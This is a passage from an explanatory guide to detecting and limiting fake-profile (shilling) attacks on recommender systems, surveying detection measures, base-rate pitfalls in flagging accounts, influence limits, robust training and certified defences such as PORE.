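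A large attack can also escape detection by shifting the target's average. Suppose 50 fake profiles give the target a 5, and the operator then recalculates the average. The target now has 55 ratings with a mean of 4.77, so each fake rating is only 0.23 from the mean. The RDMA of the four-item fake profile falls to 0.002, well below the real user's. An operator can avoid this by using means and counts from before the suspicious accounts arrived, which is another reason to save old versions of the data.

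*Profile Injection Attack Detection for Securing Collaborative Recommender Systems* (Williams, 2006) describes a variant called WDMA that divides by the square of an item's number of ratings, so obscure items count even more. In the example above, it makes the fake profile's score about 40 times the real user's instead of nine times. Williams found it the most informative of the general measures. Another measure compares a profile's length with the average, which would expose fake users who rate every film, like those in Lam and Riedl's experiment. It cannot detect fake profiles of ordinary length.

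### Similarity to the nearest neighbours

Fake profiles that an attacker creates from one template usually resemble each other. To measure this, a detector calculates the Pearson correlation between a profile and every other profile, then averages the k highest values.

The detector can miss a small group of fakes if k is too large. Suppose four fakes correlate with one another at 0.9 and with their closest real neighbours at 0.5. With k set to 25, a fake's neighbours are the three other fakes and 22 real users, so its average correlation is 0.55, which might be normal for the site. With k set to 2, both neighbours are fakes and the average is 0.9. But with a very small k, the detector has to discount similarities based on few shared items, as many recommenders do.

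Williams used two versions side by side. One averaged similarity over 450 neighbours, about half the users in the data, and the other over only two, with a discount for small overlaps. The 450-neighbour version worked well on very long random profiles, which were unusually unlike most users. It also worked on short average profiles, which were unusually similar to most users. It was weakest on profiles of medium length, about as long as those of most real users. An operator should therefore look for both unusually low and unusually high similarity.

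### Classifiers trained on simulated attacks

Because each measure has gaps, Burke, Mobasher and their colleagues combined many of them in a classifier, software that learns from labelled examples to tell fake profiles from genuine ones. Williams tested a version with 15 measures. Six were general, like those above, and most of the others were designed to detect traces of a particular type of attack.

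To look for an average attack, the software treats each top-rated item in the profile as a possible target and calculates how closely the remaining ratings match the items' averages. Real people disagree with the average about at least some films, so a very close match is suspicious. To look for a segment attack, it measures the gap between the profile's top ratings and its other ratings. The last measure checks whether many profiles seem to have the same target, because one profile may look like an average attack by coincidence, but a thousand with the same target probably don't.

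The data contained 100,000 MovieLens ratings of 1,682 films by 943 users. Williams split the data in half, trained the classifier on one half with simulated attacks added, and tested it on the other half with new fake profiles. The segment profiles were built around Harrison Ford films in training and horror films in the test, so the classifier could not detect them simply by memorising the films.

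The classifier easily found random and bandwagon profiles, even short ones. Average and segment profiles were harder to find when they were short, with filler ratings for 50 films, or about 3% of the total. For random, average and bandwagon promotion attacks of this kind, the classifier caught a smaller share of the fakes as the attack grew. Williams attributes this to the fakes making their own rating patterns seem normal, as in the RDMA example.

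Segment attacks showed the reverse pattern. The classifier did very poorly when fakes made up only 0.5% of users, improved as their number grew, and almost neutralised the attack once they reached 3%. This is worse for the operator because very small segment attacks already moved predictions about as far as an average attack ten or more times their size, so an attacker has no reason to add enough profiles to reach 3%.

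The classifier also wrongly excluded about 3% of genuine profiles from the calculation of recommendations when no attack was under way. The mean absolute error rose only from 0.7742 to 0.7772, which was not statistically significant. But recommendations could still be worse for a minority of users, because the profiles that look most like attacks include those of people with eccentric tastes, whose ratings are valuable to the few others who share those tastes.

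A detector that misses some fakes can still be useful. The earlier detector by Chirita and colleagues caught fewer fakes than the new classifier, but it reduced the effect of small average attacks on predictions by half or more. An operator comparing detectors should therefore count the fakes each one finds, and also repeat the simulated attack with each one running to measure how much the recommendations change.

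### How to read a high score

Similar measures remain in use. *Neural Network-Based Ensemble Approach to Detect Informed Attacks for Multiple Targets* (Kumar and Singh, 2025) uses RDMA, WDMA, profile length and similarity to neighbours to find fake profiles among 610 MovieLens users. It trains five standard classifiers, keeps the best three and trains a small neural network to combine their outputs.

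They tested it against two attacks that require more knowledge than most attacks do. The "probe" attack is much like the average attack described earlier. In the "power user" attack, the fake profiles imitate the site's most active users, who overlap with many other users. The 24 scenarios varied the goal, the number of target items (one or ten) and the number of fake profiles (1%, 10% or 20%).

Kumar and Singh report that 90% to 97% of the profiles the detector flagged were fake (precision) and that it flagged 91% to 97% of all fakes (recall). Accuracy, the share of all profiles, real and fake, that it classified correctly, was around 90% in most scenarios, about four percentage points higher than with a simple vote among the three classifiers. Accuracy was lower against power-user attacks than against probe attacks, and lower with ten targets than with one.

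These figures are inconsistent. For power-user attacks with 1% fakes, the paper reports accuracy below 90%, but if 1% of the tested profiles were fake, a detector with 95% precision and 91% recall would be about 99.9% accurate. The scores must come from tests with different mixtures of profiles or from an unusual calculation. The test also had very few fakes, since 1% of 610 users is six profiles, and only about two of those would be in the 30% of the data set aside for the final test. The experiment suggests that combining classifiers helps on this dataset, but its results can't be used to predict how many of the accounts flagged on a live site would be fake.

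In an older study, Williams trained a decision tree to identify the type of attack, and it classified 97.4% of profiles correctly. But roughly 90% of those profiles were genuine, so the score is less impressive than it looks. Most of the mistakes were confusions between random and bandwagon profiles, which would matter little to an operator who treats both the same way.

### Finding near copies without labelled examples

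Classifiers need examples of attacks to learn from, and most operators have few confirmed ones. In *Unsupervised Shilling Detection for Collaborative Filtering*, Mehta (2007) criticised earlier detectors for low precision and for needing a lot of training data. Mehta developed two statistical methods that need no labels, and reported high accuracy for both. One uses principal component analysis (PCA), which summarises a large table by its main patterns, such as groups of users whose ratings rise and fall together.

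An invented example shows why near copies stand out. A site has 9,900 genuine users, whose ratings correlate with one another at 0.1 because most people agree a little about which films are good. It also has 100 fake profiles that correlate with one another at 0.9. To keep the sums simple, the fakes don't correlate with the real users at all. In this case, the size of the pattern that a group produces is:

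size = 1 + (accounts in the group − 1) × correlation within the group

The genuine users' shared taste has a size of 1 + 9,899 × 0.1 ≈ 991, and the fakes' pattern has a size of 1 + 99 × 0.9 ≈ 90. No other pattern in this simplified data is larger than 0.9. The fakes therefore produce the second-largest pattern although they make up only 1% of the accounts, and the software can detect it without a description of what an attack looks like.

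In real data, genuine users also form groups. By the same formula, 450 horror fans who correlated with one another at 0.2 and with nobody else would produce a pattern of 91, as large as the fakes' pattern. PCA finds groups of similar profiles, but someone still has to work out why they are similar. The analysis also needs a complete table, but most users have rated only a small share of the items, so the operator has to choose a value for the missing ratings. Someone also has to decide how many profiles to flag without knowing how large the attack is.

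*Advancing Recommender Systems by mitigating Shilling attacks* (2024) adds a simple rule to PCA that flags any profile whose correlation with more than a set number of other profiles exceeds a threshold. The threshold has to be very high because a lower one would also flag genuine users.

The method mainly assumes that fakes are unusually alike. According to *Attack Detection Using Item Vector Shift in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders* (2023), earlier researchers designed effective attacks whose profiles were not unusually highly correlated, and detectors based on PCA could not find these profiles accurately. In the example above, fakes with a correlation of only 0.1 would produce a pattern of 11 instead of 90, which could easily be hard to distinguish from the many small groups of fans on a real site.

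### Groups that act on the same items

Fake profiles with dissimilar ratings still have to act on the same target. A detector can look for this by building a graph that links accounts to the items they clicked, rated or bought. A coordinated group appears as a few accounts and a few items with far more links between them than chance would produce.

Whether two items share far more visitors than chance would produce depends on how popular they are. In a made-up example, a site has a million accounts, and 100,000 of them have visited each of two bestsellers. If the visits were unrelated, about 10,000 accounts would have visited both, so another 30 would not be noticeable. Two obscure products with 200 visitors each would share an average of only 0.04 visitors by chance, so 30 shared visitors would need another explanation.

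The explanation may be innocent. Both products might come from the same small shop, or a blog might have linked to both. Each further coincidence makes an innocent explanation less likely, so the investigator can check whether the 30 accounts also share other obscure, unrelated items, and whether they visited those items in the same order or within the same hour.

In the Taobao fraud, paid groups click on popular products and one poor product. An operator can look for this by checking whether unusually many of the poor product's visitors also visited one of the popular ones. If 10% of all accounts have visited a certain kettle, then about 20 of the 200 visitors to a poor-quality lamp should have visited it too. If 150 of them have, the link is suspicious. If the same accounts worked for several sellers, they would also have visited other obscure products in common, which would help the operator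 separate them from the lamp's genuine visitors.

Researchers have automated the search for such groups in several ways. Williams mentions an early method by Su, Zeng and Chen that found groups of very similar attackers, though only in a simplified scenario. Kumar and Singh describe a more recent one by Fuzhi Zhang and colleagues (2020), which works in three steps:

1. It builds a graph that connects users according to how they rate items.
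2. It gives each user a short list of numbers that describes their position in the graph, then sorts users with similar lists into candidate groups.
3. It uses a second round of clustering to pick out the suspicious groups.

The method did better on Amazon and Netflix data than the ones it was compared with. Kumar and Singh point out that it becomes ineffective when the graph is poor, which can happen when users have few ratings or many links are accidental. This is a serious limitation for new sites, where most users have rated very little.

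Group detection has a clear advantage over judging profiles individually because the accounts in an attack share a target. An attacker can vary the filler items and ratings in each profile almost without limit, but 200 accounts promoting one lamp must all act on that lamp. The attacker can spread these actions over a longer time or hide them among other activity, but both take time or money and therefore lengthen the break-even time. The advantage is smaller against attacks that need only a handful of accounts.

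Shared devices and payment methods can link accounts whose ratings have nothing in common. They can be stronger evidence than ratings because they cost an attacker more to change.

### Attackers who know the detector

Most of these results come from attackers who made no effort to hide. Williams also tested fake profiles with small random changes to their ratings, made to blur the patterns that the classifier looks for. The classifier's recall fell by more than 37% on short average profiles used for promotion and by more than half on random profiles used for demotion. On a system without a detector, the best of the disguised promotion attacks moved predictions nearly as far as the undisguised versions.

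This weakens an argument Williams makes earlier in the same work. Williams reasons that the known attack types work well because researchers designed them around the recommendation formula, so an attacker who departs from them should get less effect per profile, need more profiles and become easier to notice. That may be true of large departures, but in these tests small ones were enough to avoid much of the detection, and the attacker lost little by making them.

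Newer attacks go further than small changes. *Manipulating Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reviews more than 30 attacks and 40 countermeasures, and describes a shift over about seven years towards attacks that train a model to imitate genuine users. Some use a generative adversarial network, in which one model produces fake profiles while another tries to tell them from real ones, so the attacker in effect practises against a detector. Huang and colleagues' optimised attack, described earlier, was also harder to detect than the older types. *Attack Detection Using Item Vector Shift in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders* notes that a detector trained to recognise one attack's signature may fail against new or mixed types.

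One good defense is to combine a detector with a recommender that is harder to manipulate. Williams tried this with a rule that reduces the similarity between two users who have fewer than 50 rated items in common. The most effective attack shifted predictions by 0.86 points when only the detector was used, but no tested attack shifted them by more than 0.06 when the rule was added. The rule works because it removes most of the influence of short profiles, which are the hardest to detect. It may be less effective against profiles full of popular films, which overlap with nearly everyone's.

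Detectors can also use different kinds of evidence. An attacker who changes ratings to avoid one measure must also disguise the age of the accounts, the timing of their actions and the devices they share. RDMA doesn't use review text, so machine-written reviews don't help an attacker evade it.

An operator can also test a detector by having an engineer try to beat it in the simulation on copied data. The engineer spends a fixed time, such as a week, building fake profiles, seeing which ones the detector flags, and adjusting the rest. How far the surviving profiles can still move the recommendations measures the detector better than its catch rate against textbook attacks. The operator can then add these profiles to the detector's training examples. On the live site, it makes sense to keep the exact thresholds private and to avoid telling a suspected attacker which measure exposed an account,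 but a defence that works only while it is secret will probably not last.

### Why most flagged accounts may be genuine

Even a good detector can be wrong about most of the accounts it flags, because genuine users far outnumber fake ones. Suppose a site has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1% are fake. The detector catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 2% of the real users:

- fake accounts flagged: 10,000 × 90% = 9,000
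- genuine accounts flagged: 990,000 × 2% = 19,800
- total flagged: 28,800, of which 9,000 ÷ 28,800 = 31% are fake

If the operator banned everyone on this list, more than two-thirds of them would be innocent. With the same catch rate and the 3% error rate that Williams measured on genuine profiles, only 23% of the flagged accounts would be fake.

The share depends on how common fakes are among the accounts that the operator checks, as well as on the detector.

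| Accounts checked | Genuine accounts wrongly flagged | Fake accounts caught | Genuine accounts flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole site, 1% fake | 2% | 9,000 | 19,800 | 31% |
| Whole site, 0.1% fake | 2% | 900 | 19,980 | 4% |
| Whole site, 1% fake, stricter detector | 0.2% | 9,000 | 1,980 | 82% |
| 10,000 accounts active on suspicious items, 20% fake | 2% | 1,800 | 160 | 92% |

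The third row is optimistic because a stricter threshold normally also misses more fakes. To match the 97% precision and recall reported for the Taobao fraud system, a detector on this site could wrongly flag only about 0.03% of genuine accounts, or 300 people. The Taobao data may have contained a larger share of fraud, which would make the same precision much easier to reach.

The last row shows the benefit of starting with the item alarms. The detector is no better than in the first row, but the operator uses it only where fakes are common. The real result would probably be somewhat worse than 92%, because genuine users who rush to a popular new item look more like fakes than the average user does.

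A second check can help in the same way if it uses different evidence. Suppose the operator checks devices and payment methods for the 28,800 accounts flagged across the whole site, and this check identifies 80% of the fake accounts and 5% of the real ones as fake. That leaves 7,200 fake accounts and 990 real ones, so 88% of the remaining accounts are fake. A second check based on ratings would help much less, because a real user whose unusual taste in films causes them to fail one such check is likely to fail the next.

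The response should depend on how strong the evidence is. When a detector first flags an account, the operator can reduce the weight of its activity in the recommendations and let the person keep using the site. If the account is genuine, the harm is small and easy to reverse. Williams' classifier excluded 3% of genuine profiles from the calculations with hardly any loss of accuracy. A mistaken ban is far worse, because the person may lose purchases, messages or a seller's income. Banning a real attacker also alerts them that they need to open new accounts.

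A ban needs more evidence than membership of a suspicious group, since the group may turn out to be a fan club. Further evidence could be a payment method shared with accounts that staff have already confirmed as fake, a record of refunded orders, or a message offering payment for reviews. Before allowing automatic bans, the operator can have staff investigate a random sample of 200 flagged accounts. If 62 are fake, the detector's precision is roughly 31%, give or take six percentage points, which is too low for it to close accounts on its own.

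## Limiting what a fake account can change

Even good detectors miss some fake accounts. *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reports that a coordinated group of fake accounts made representative detectors less effective in tests. An operator can reduce the damage from missed fakes by limiting how much any one account can change, without deciding whether the account is fake. Some limits are simple rules, while others require a different training method or thousands of models at once.

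### Making accounts and actions more expensive

The simplest limit is a check on new accounts. *DSybil* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2009) describes drawbacks in all the usual checks. Each passport or payment card belongs to a real person, but asking for one raises privacy concerns and scares users away. A code sent by text message also takes away some privacy, and it does little to stop attackers where phone numbers are cheap. Attackers can get other people to solve CAPTCHAs for them. A sign-up fee would drive away many of the people whose free opinions make a recommender useful.

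Even a check that limited attackers to one account per computer could fail, because so few honest users rate any given item. If 1% of the users on a site with 10 million rate an item, an attacker with 100,000 hijacked computers could cast as many votes for it as all the honest users combined.

Yu and colleagues preferred a check that requires computing time. Once an item has an extraordinary number of votes, such as a billion, each voting account has to solve a weekly puzzle that takes a computer one minute. One computer could keep about 10,000 accounts active this way, so casting 10 billion votes would take a million computers. This wouldn't stop a seller with 200 fake accounts, but it limits the size of an attack, and some of the methods below need such a limit.

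The purchase rule discussed earlier can make attackers pay for every rating as well as every account. An operator can make it stricter by counting a rating only after the return period has passed. The rule disadvantages honest users who received the item as a gift or bought it elsewhere, though their opinions may be just as good.

Limiting how many ratings an account can enter each day makes long profiles slow to build. The fake users in Lam and Riedl's 2004 experiment each rated all 3,404 films, which would take more than two months at 50 ratings a day. However, Lam and Riedl's *Privacy, Shilling, and The Value of Information in Recommender Systems* reports that some MovieLens members happily enter hundreds or even thousands of ratings, and that rating films is one of the main reasons people use the site. An operator can accept all of a member's ratings and use them for that member's own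 recommendations, but count only the first 50 a day towards other people's.

A waiting period delays the attacker's income. In the earlier example, an attack that costs $400 and earns $30 a day yields a $500 profit if the operator needs 30 days to undo it. If new activity doesn't count for the first 14 days, the attack earns money for only 16 days and the profit falls to $80. With a 17-day wait, the attacker loses $10.

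These figures hold only if the operator examines activity during the wait. If nobody looks until the recommendations change, the wait postpones the attack and the clean-up by the same amount, and the attacker still makes $500. Attackers can also open accounts in advance, so a wait that starts with each action protects better than one that starts when the account opens. A bookshop could probably hold back ratings for two weeks, but the same delay would make a news site's recommendations out of date.

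### Capping accounts that have no track record

A cap limits how much weight an account can have, so the attacker needs more accounts for the same effect. In the example of user-based filtering near the beginning, two fake profiles with a weight of 0.7 each raised a prediction from 2.94 to 3.80. The shift depends on their total weight, which is 1.4:

accounts needed = total fake weight needed ÷ weight allowed per account

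If the operator caps the weight of unproven accounts at 0.1, the attacker needs 14 fakes instead of two to raise the prediction to 3.80. The genuine neighbours keep their weights, so the prediction with 14 fakes is 3.5 + (−1.00 + 14 × 0.1 × 1.4) ÷ (1.8 + 14 × 0.1) = 3.80.

The table applies the same ratio to the attack with 200 accounts that earns $30 a day. All the numbers are invented.

| Cap on weight | Accounts needed | Cost at $2 each | Break-even time | Cost at $10 each, with a purchase | Break-even time |
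|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (each fake has 0.7) | 200 | $400 | 13 days | $2,000 | 67 days |
| 0.35 | 400 | $800 | 27 days | $4,000 | 133 days |
| 0.1 | 1,400 | $2,800 | 93 days | $14,000 | 467 days |

The cap forces an attacker to buy more accounts, so it achieves little where accounts are almost free. In the Cambridge index, the average price of verifying an Amazon account is $0.12. At that price, 1,400 accounts would cost $168 and the attack would break even in under six days. A cap and an entry cost therefore work much better together than separately.

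The cap must also treat unproven accounts differently from established ones. If the operator capped every account's weight at 0.1, the genuine neighbours would have less influence too. The prediction would start at 3.00, and two fakes would still raise it to 3.76. In a system that keeps only the 20 nearest neighbours, the operator should apply the cap before choosing them. Otherwise, fakes can displace genuine users from the group, leaving fewer genuine ratings to offset the fake ones.

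A cap on repeated actions can apply to everyone, because honest users lose very little. They seldom need to repeat an action, and viewing the same pair of items ten times reveals hardly more about their taste than viewing it once. Suppose an attacker needs 500 joint visits to link two items. One account can make them all if there is no limit, but the attacker needs 500 accounts if each can add only one joint visit to a pair. The limit is useless if visits from people who aren't logged in also count, because the attacker can then start a new session for each visit.

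### Letting accounts earn influence

A permanent cap would waste the opinions of good raters, so researchers have looked for ways to let accounts earn more weight, most obviously by having been accurate in the past. In *Is Trust Robust?*, O'Donovan and Smyth scored an account's trustworthiness for a film by the share of its predictions for that film that came close to other users' ratings. They combined this score with similarity to set the account's weight. On the ratings of 943 MovieLens users, the method reduced the average error by 22% when there was no attack.

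However, the method made attacks worse because the fake profiles raised one another's trust scores. Every fake gave *Toy Story* a 5, so each one predicted the others' ratings perfectly and earned more trust than a real user. When fakes made up 15% of the profiles, the predicted rating for *Toy Story* rose by about 1.6 stars, twice as much as under the ordinary formula.

O'Donovan and Smyth then let only 100 selected profiles judge the others. Choosing the judges at random, or choosing a varied group, reduced the shift to about 0.6. When all the judges were known to be genuine, it fell to 0.2, but an operator with a complete list of genuine users would hardly need the method. A practical substitute is to choose old accounts as judges, which should work well if all the fakes are new. The experiment covered one popular film with 452 ratings, so it doesn't show how well the method would protect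 an obscure item.

Another weakness is that an account can earn a good reputation without contributing anything. Oostendorp and Sami studied this on the discussion site Slashdot in *The Copied Item Injection Attack*. A site that rewards well-rated contributions gives people a reason to copy material that others have already rated highly and use the resulting influence later.

The influence limiter deals with both weaknesses. Resnick and Sami (2008), in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, explain how it works for one user, whom we can call Alice:

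1. When an account rates an item, the system records how far that rating changed Alice's prediction.
2. If Alice later rates the item herself, the system checks whether the change made her prediction more or less accurate.
3. The account gains influence over Alice's predictions if it helped and loses influence if it did harm.

Other fake accounts can't vouch for the account, because only Alice's ratings count. The account gains little by copying a widespread opinion, because the prediction already reflects that opinion and barely changes.

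The limit on harm is:

most harm allowed on the next item = net improvement so far + c ÷ n

Here, n is the number of fake accounts the operator wants to withstand, and c is the total damage the operator will accept. Suppose n is 1,000 and c is 1. A new account can do at most 0.001 units of damage. An account that has improved Alice's predictions by 2 units can do at most 2.001 units of damage, which would leave her 0.001 units worse off overall. A thousand fakes could therefore add no more than 1 unit of error in total, whatever ratings they give.

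Honest newcomers start with the same tiny allowance, so the system ignores much of the information in their ratings at first. Resnick and Sami proved that the information lost from each honest rater is at most proportional to the logarithm of n ÷ c. As a rough illustration, if each helpful rating doubled an account's allowance, an account that started at 0.001 would need about 10 helpful ratings to reach 1. Withstanding a million fakes instead of a thousand would require a starting allowance a thousand times smaller, but honest raters would need only about 20 helpful ratings to reach 1.

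They also proved that every method with this kind of guarantee loses at least that much information in the worst case. A system needs many ratings to tell a knowledgeable person from somebody who is guessing, and it has to limit the influence of both until it has them. If an attacker could create unlimited accounts, the system would have to ignore honest users completely. This is a good reason to combine influence limits with a cost for each account.

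The guarantee covers only one user, or one group that receives identical recommendations, so small amounts of damage to many users could add up. It also counts only the immediate effect of each rating. An attacker might place ratings that do no immediate harm but distort later predictions. Resnick and Sami considered this a serious threat because well-known formulas make the later effects easy to anticipate. A seller could also rate many films honestly and then use the influence gained to promote one bad product. Alice would be no worse off overall, but the seller might still make the sale.

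DSybil, by Yu and colleagues, is for simpler choices, where a user finds each item either good or bad. Its main rule is that if the voters a user already trusts helped enough in choosing an item, nobody gains more of that user's trust from it. Fake accounts therefore can't build influence by voting for items that were already easy to recommend, but some honest voters also miss out on trust.

The researchers tested the system on a year of data from Digg, a site where people voted for news stories. About 12% of its recommendations were bad even when each story could have up to 10 billion fake votes against an average of 1,239 honest ones. The share was about 6% if Alice had used the system for a day before the attack began and 4% if she had used it for a month. These results depend on a small number of honest people casting many of the votes, as happened on Digg. Alice also has to say what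 she thought of the items she chose. Yu and colleagues didn't claim that the method would work for five-star ratings like Amazon's.

*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* offers a related guarantee for people who must repeatedly decide whether to deal with one another. It protects groups with incompatible tastes at the same time, which would be valuable to a recommender's users. However, its main example is people who do each other favours, so the method would need considerable adaptation for use in a recommender.

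### Training the model to resist fake ratings

The operator can also change how the model learns. In *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems* (2009), Yan and Van Roy found that common nearest-neighbour methods can be highly vulnerable, while two classes they call linear and asymptotically linear are relatively robust. An operator who can't replace the algorithm may still be able to change its training.

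Ordinary matrix factorisation usually minimises the squares of its errors. An error of three stars counts nine times as much as an error of one, so a few extreme ratings can shift a prediction a lot. Robust matrix factorisation limits this effect, for example by squaring errors only up to one star and letting the penalty grow in a straight line beyond that.

The table shows the effect in the simplest possible model, which learns one predicted rating for each item. The honest users all rate the item 2, and five fake accounts rate it 5.

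| Honest ratings | Fake ratings | Prediction with squared errors | Prediction with limited pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 3.9 | 4.4 |

The robust method halves the damage when there are ten honest ratings, but it does more harm than good when there are only three, because the honest ratings are then the unusual ones and the method limits their influence instead. Real models also learn from a user's other ratings, which can help, but an operator should still test such a method on obscure items. Methods that discard unusual ratings altogether have the same problem. They also discard some honest ratings, which can make recommendations worse when nobody is attacking.

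Adversarial training makes no attempt to decide which ratings are unusual. Fake profiles do their damage by changing the numbers that a model learns for each user and item. The training therefore prepares the model for bad changes to those numbers. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation*, write the quantity to minimise as:

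L(θ) + λ × L(θ + Δ)

Here, θ is all the numbers the model has learned, and L measures its error on the training data. Δ is the change to θ that increases this error most without exceeding a size limit, ε. The operator chooses ε and also λ, which sets how much the error under Δ counts. At each step, the software finds Δ and then adjusts θ to reduce the error both with and without that change.

In an invented example, one version of a model has an error of 0.20, which rises to 0.60 after the worst small change. Another has an error of 0.22, which rises to only 0.30. The first version is better under ordinary training, which minimizes only the error before the change. Adversarial training with λ set to 1 minimizes the sum of the two errors, so it leads to the second version, whose total is 0.22 + 0.30 = 0.52, compared with 0.20 + 0.60 = 0.80 for the first.

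This suggests that robustness reduces accuracy somewhat, as it often does in image recognition. In recommenders, though, adversarial training often raises accuracy. Zhang and colleagues proved that this can happen in a simplified system with one item. Given the same partly trained model, another round of adversarial training made it less likely to misjudge a user than another round of ordinary training did, with or without fake profiles. The proof assumes that the changes are small and that users' tastes are clear compared with the random noise in the data.

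*Improving the Shortest Plank* (2024) points out that an attack may affect only a minority of users, and that making the same small changes for everyone gives the vulnerable ones too little protection. Zhang and colleagues' method, PamaCF, gives each user a different limit on the size of these changes, based on the size of the numbers the model has learned for that user. On average, it improved the original model's recommendations by 13.84% and reduced the success of attacks by 44.92% compared with the best earlier defence. The second figure is relative, so a reduction of that size would cut an attack's reach from 2% of users to 1.1%.

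*Toward Robust Recommendation via Real-time Vicinal Defense* (2023) sets a stricter standard, under which a good defence should keep the target item no more popular than before the attack, maintain accuracy and take a tolerable amount of extra time. PamaCF doesn't fully meet the first condition. On MovieLens data, PamaCF and two other defences weakened the newer attack from *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026), but that attack still outperformed older ones.

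Language models offer another way to adjust the training. The survey *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes LoRec, a method that uses a language model to estimate how likely each user is to be a fraud and gives suspicious users less weight. Like a detector, LoRec still depends on spotting the attacker.

### Guaranteeing part of the list

None of these training methods guarantees that a model will withstand a particular number of fake accounts. *PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method which guarantees that at least r of a user's top N items will stay on the list if there are no more than e fake accounts, whatever those accounts rate. With N = 10, e = 5 and r = 6, for example, five fake accounts could replace at most four of the ten items.

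The method works by voting:

1. Choose a small group of users at random and train a recommender on their ratings alone.
2. Repeat this many times with different groups. The main experiments used 100,000.
3. Let each small recommender vote for one item for each user in its group.
4. Give each user the items with the most votes.

A fake account can affect only the recommenders whose groups contain it. The table shows the share of groups with no fake accounts, calculated for a site with 6,040 genuine users, the number in one of the MovieLens datasets.

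| Users in each group | 1 fake account | 10 fake accounts | 60 fake accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 92% | 42% | 0.6% |
| 50 | 99% | 92% | 61% |

Smaller groups are more likely to be free of fake accounts, but each recommender then learns from fewer people and may be less accurate. Calculating the guarantee also requires knowing how far ahead the leading items are in the vote, because an item that wins narrowly is easier to displace.

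Without an attack, the voting did not reduce accuracy much and sometimes improved it. The next table shows the share of each user's top ten that matched items the researchers had set aside from that user's real ratings.

| Dataset | Method | One ordinary model | With PORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 ratings | Item-based | 33.1% | 33.3% |
| 100,000 ratings | Learned ranking model | 35.0% | 35.2% |
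| 1 million ratings | Item-based | 27.0% | 26.3% |
| 1 million ratings | Learned ranking model | 32.4% | 36.3% |

Jia and colleagues used larger groups in these accuracy tests than in most of their tests of the guarantee, so the best figures for accuracy and for protection come from different settings. But they reported that group size made little difference to accuracy when there was no attack.

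PORE's main limitation is that it doesn't control which items fill the places its guarantee leaves open. Even if it guarantees that nine items out of ten will stay, a seller promoting one product needs only the tenth place. Jia and colleagues designed the method against attacks meant to ruin recommendations in general, and left a guarantee against promotion for future work. PORE therefore protects better against sabotage by a rival service than against sellers who buy clicks and reviews.

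The guarantee can also fall to zero when there are many fakes, and the calculation starts from data assumed to be clean. Training takes a lot of computing power, although the small recommenders can be trained at the same time. For a dataset with 10 million ratings, the researchers trained 1,000 recommenders instead of 100,000.

PORE allows each fake account to rate every item, which is more than most sites would tolerate. *Node-aware Bi-smoothing* (2023) adapts the idea to attackers who can rate only a limited number of items. It makes many altered copies of the data, each with some users and some individual ratings randomly removed. A fake account has no effect on a copy if it disappears itself or loses all its ratings:

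chance of no effect = chance of removing the user + chance of keeping the user × (chance of removing a rating)^(number of ratings)

Suppose each user and each rating has an 80% chance of being removed from a copy. If ten fake accounts have 30 ratings each, all ten accounts disappear from about 11% of the copies. If a rate limit holds them to three ratings each, all ten disappear from about 36%. A rate limit may therefore also strengthen a mathematical guarantee.

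### What honest users and small sellers give up

Most of these protections favour people who have been on the site for a long time. This affects sellers too, because a new seller's first customers are often new users. Suppose a new seller's product has 20 genuine ratings, 12 of them from accounts less than a month old, and a rival's product has 2,000, of which 300 come from such accounts. If the site ignores ratings from accounts in their first month, the rival loses 15% of its ratings and the new seller loses 60%. If the site requires ten ratings before it recommends a product, it will stop recommending the new seller's product, which has only eight left.

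An operator could reserve a few places for new products and fill them at random. Fake ratings can't influence a random draw, but a seller who lists the same product a hundred times would get a hundred chances, so the operator could give each seller one entry. Some customers would see less suitable products in those places, but that is a small drawback if it helps honest newcomers get their first ratings.

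Stronger identity checks reduce users' privacy. Lam and Riedl note that Amazon let reviewers choose to display a "Real Name" label, which gave readers some reason to trust them without making everyone give up their pseudonyms. An operator could offer a similar choice for recommendations. Ratings from people who verify a payment card would count at once, while everyone else's would count after two weeks. The site could record the date of the check and delete the documents. Still, someone rating books about an illness may have a good reason to stay anonymous, and would have less influence as a result.

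Keeping less data protects privacy but may help attackers. Each extra rating from the same person improves the recommendations less than the one before, so Lam and Riedl suggested that a site could stop collecting ratings once it knew enough about someone. But items with few ratings are easier to promote, and keeping only a few ratings from each user might leave every item vulnerable. Deleting some of a fake profile's ratings could also make the rest look more human.

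Lam and Riedl raised these as questions but didn't test them, and some of their points favour collecting less data. An attacker would have to know which ratings the site keeps. If the site also chose which items each person could rate, an attacker might never get to rate the target. An operator who wants to reduce the data could first delete the ratings that contribute least from a copy and repeat the simulated attacks on it, checking especially the items that already have few ratings.

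## Repairing the damage and judging whether the protection works

Limits on fake accounts make an attack smaller, but some attacks will still change the recommendations. When an operator finds one, the seller keeps earning until somebody stops it, so the order of the work matters:

1. Confirm that the activity is fake and that it changed the recommendations.
2. Stop the target item's extra exposure.
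3. Discount the suspect interactions.
4. Retrain the model from clean data, or remove their effect from it.
5. Check what moved.
6. Hear appeals.
7. Record the case.

### Stopping the exposure while the investigation continues

In the comparison run, the invented kitchen knife appeared on 2.0% of lists with all the data and on 0.1% without new and unverified accounts. This shows that those accounts changed the recommendations, but the investigator still needs separate evidence that they are fake, such as a shared payment method. If accounts are fake but haven't changed the lists, the case can wait.

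The operator can limit the knife's exposure before proving an attack. On a site that shows 100,000 lists a day, the knife has gone from appearing in about 100 of them to 2,000. The operator can cap it at 100 a day during the investigation. At the click and purchase rates in the earlier break-even example, 1,000 impressions earn a seller $10, so the cap costs the seller $19 a day. If the investigation finds after two days that the knife's popularity is real, the seller has lost about $38, and the operator can make up for it by showing the knife in 3,800 extra lists. If the attack was meant to demote an item, the operator instead restores that item's earlier places.

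A site needs stronger evidence before it punishes the seller. The seller's item may be only a filler, and if the site bans every item that attracts fake activity, somebody will eventually buy fake activity to get a rival's item banned.

### Why deleting the accounts is not enough

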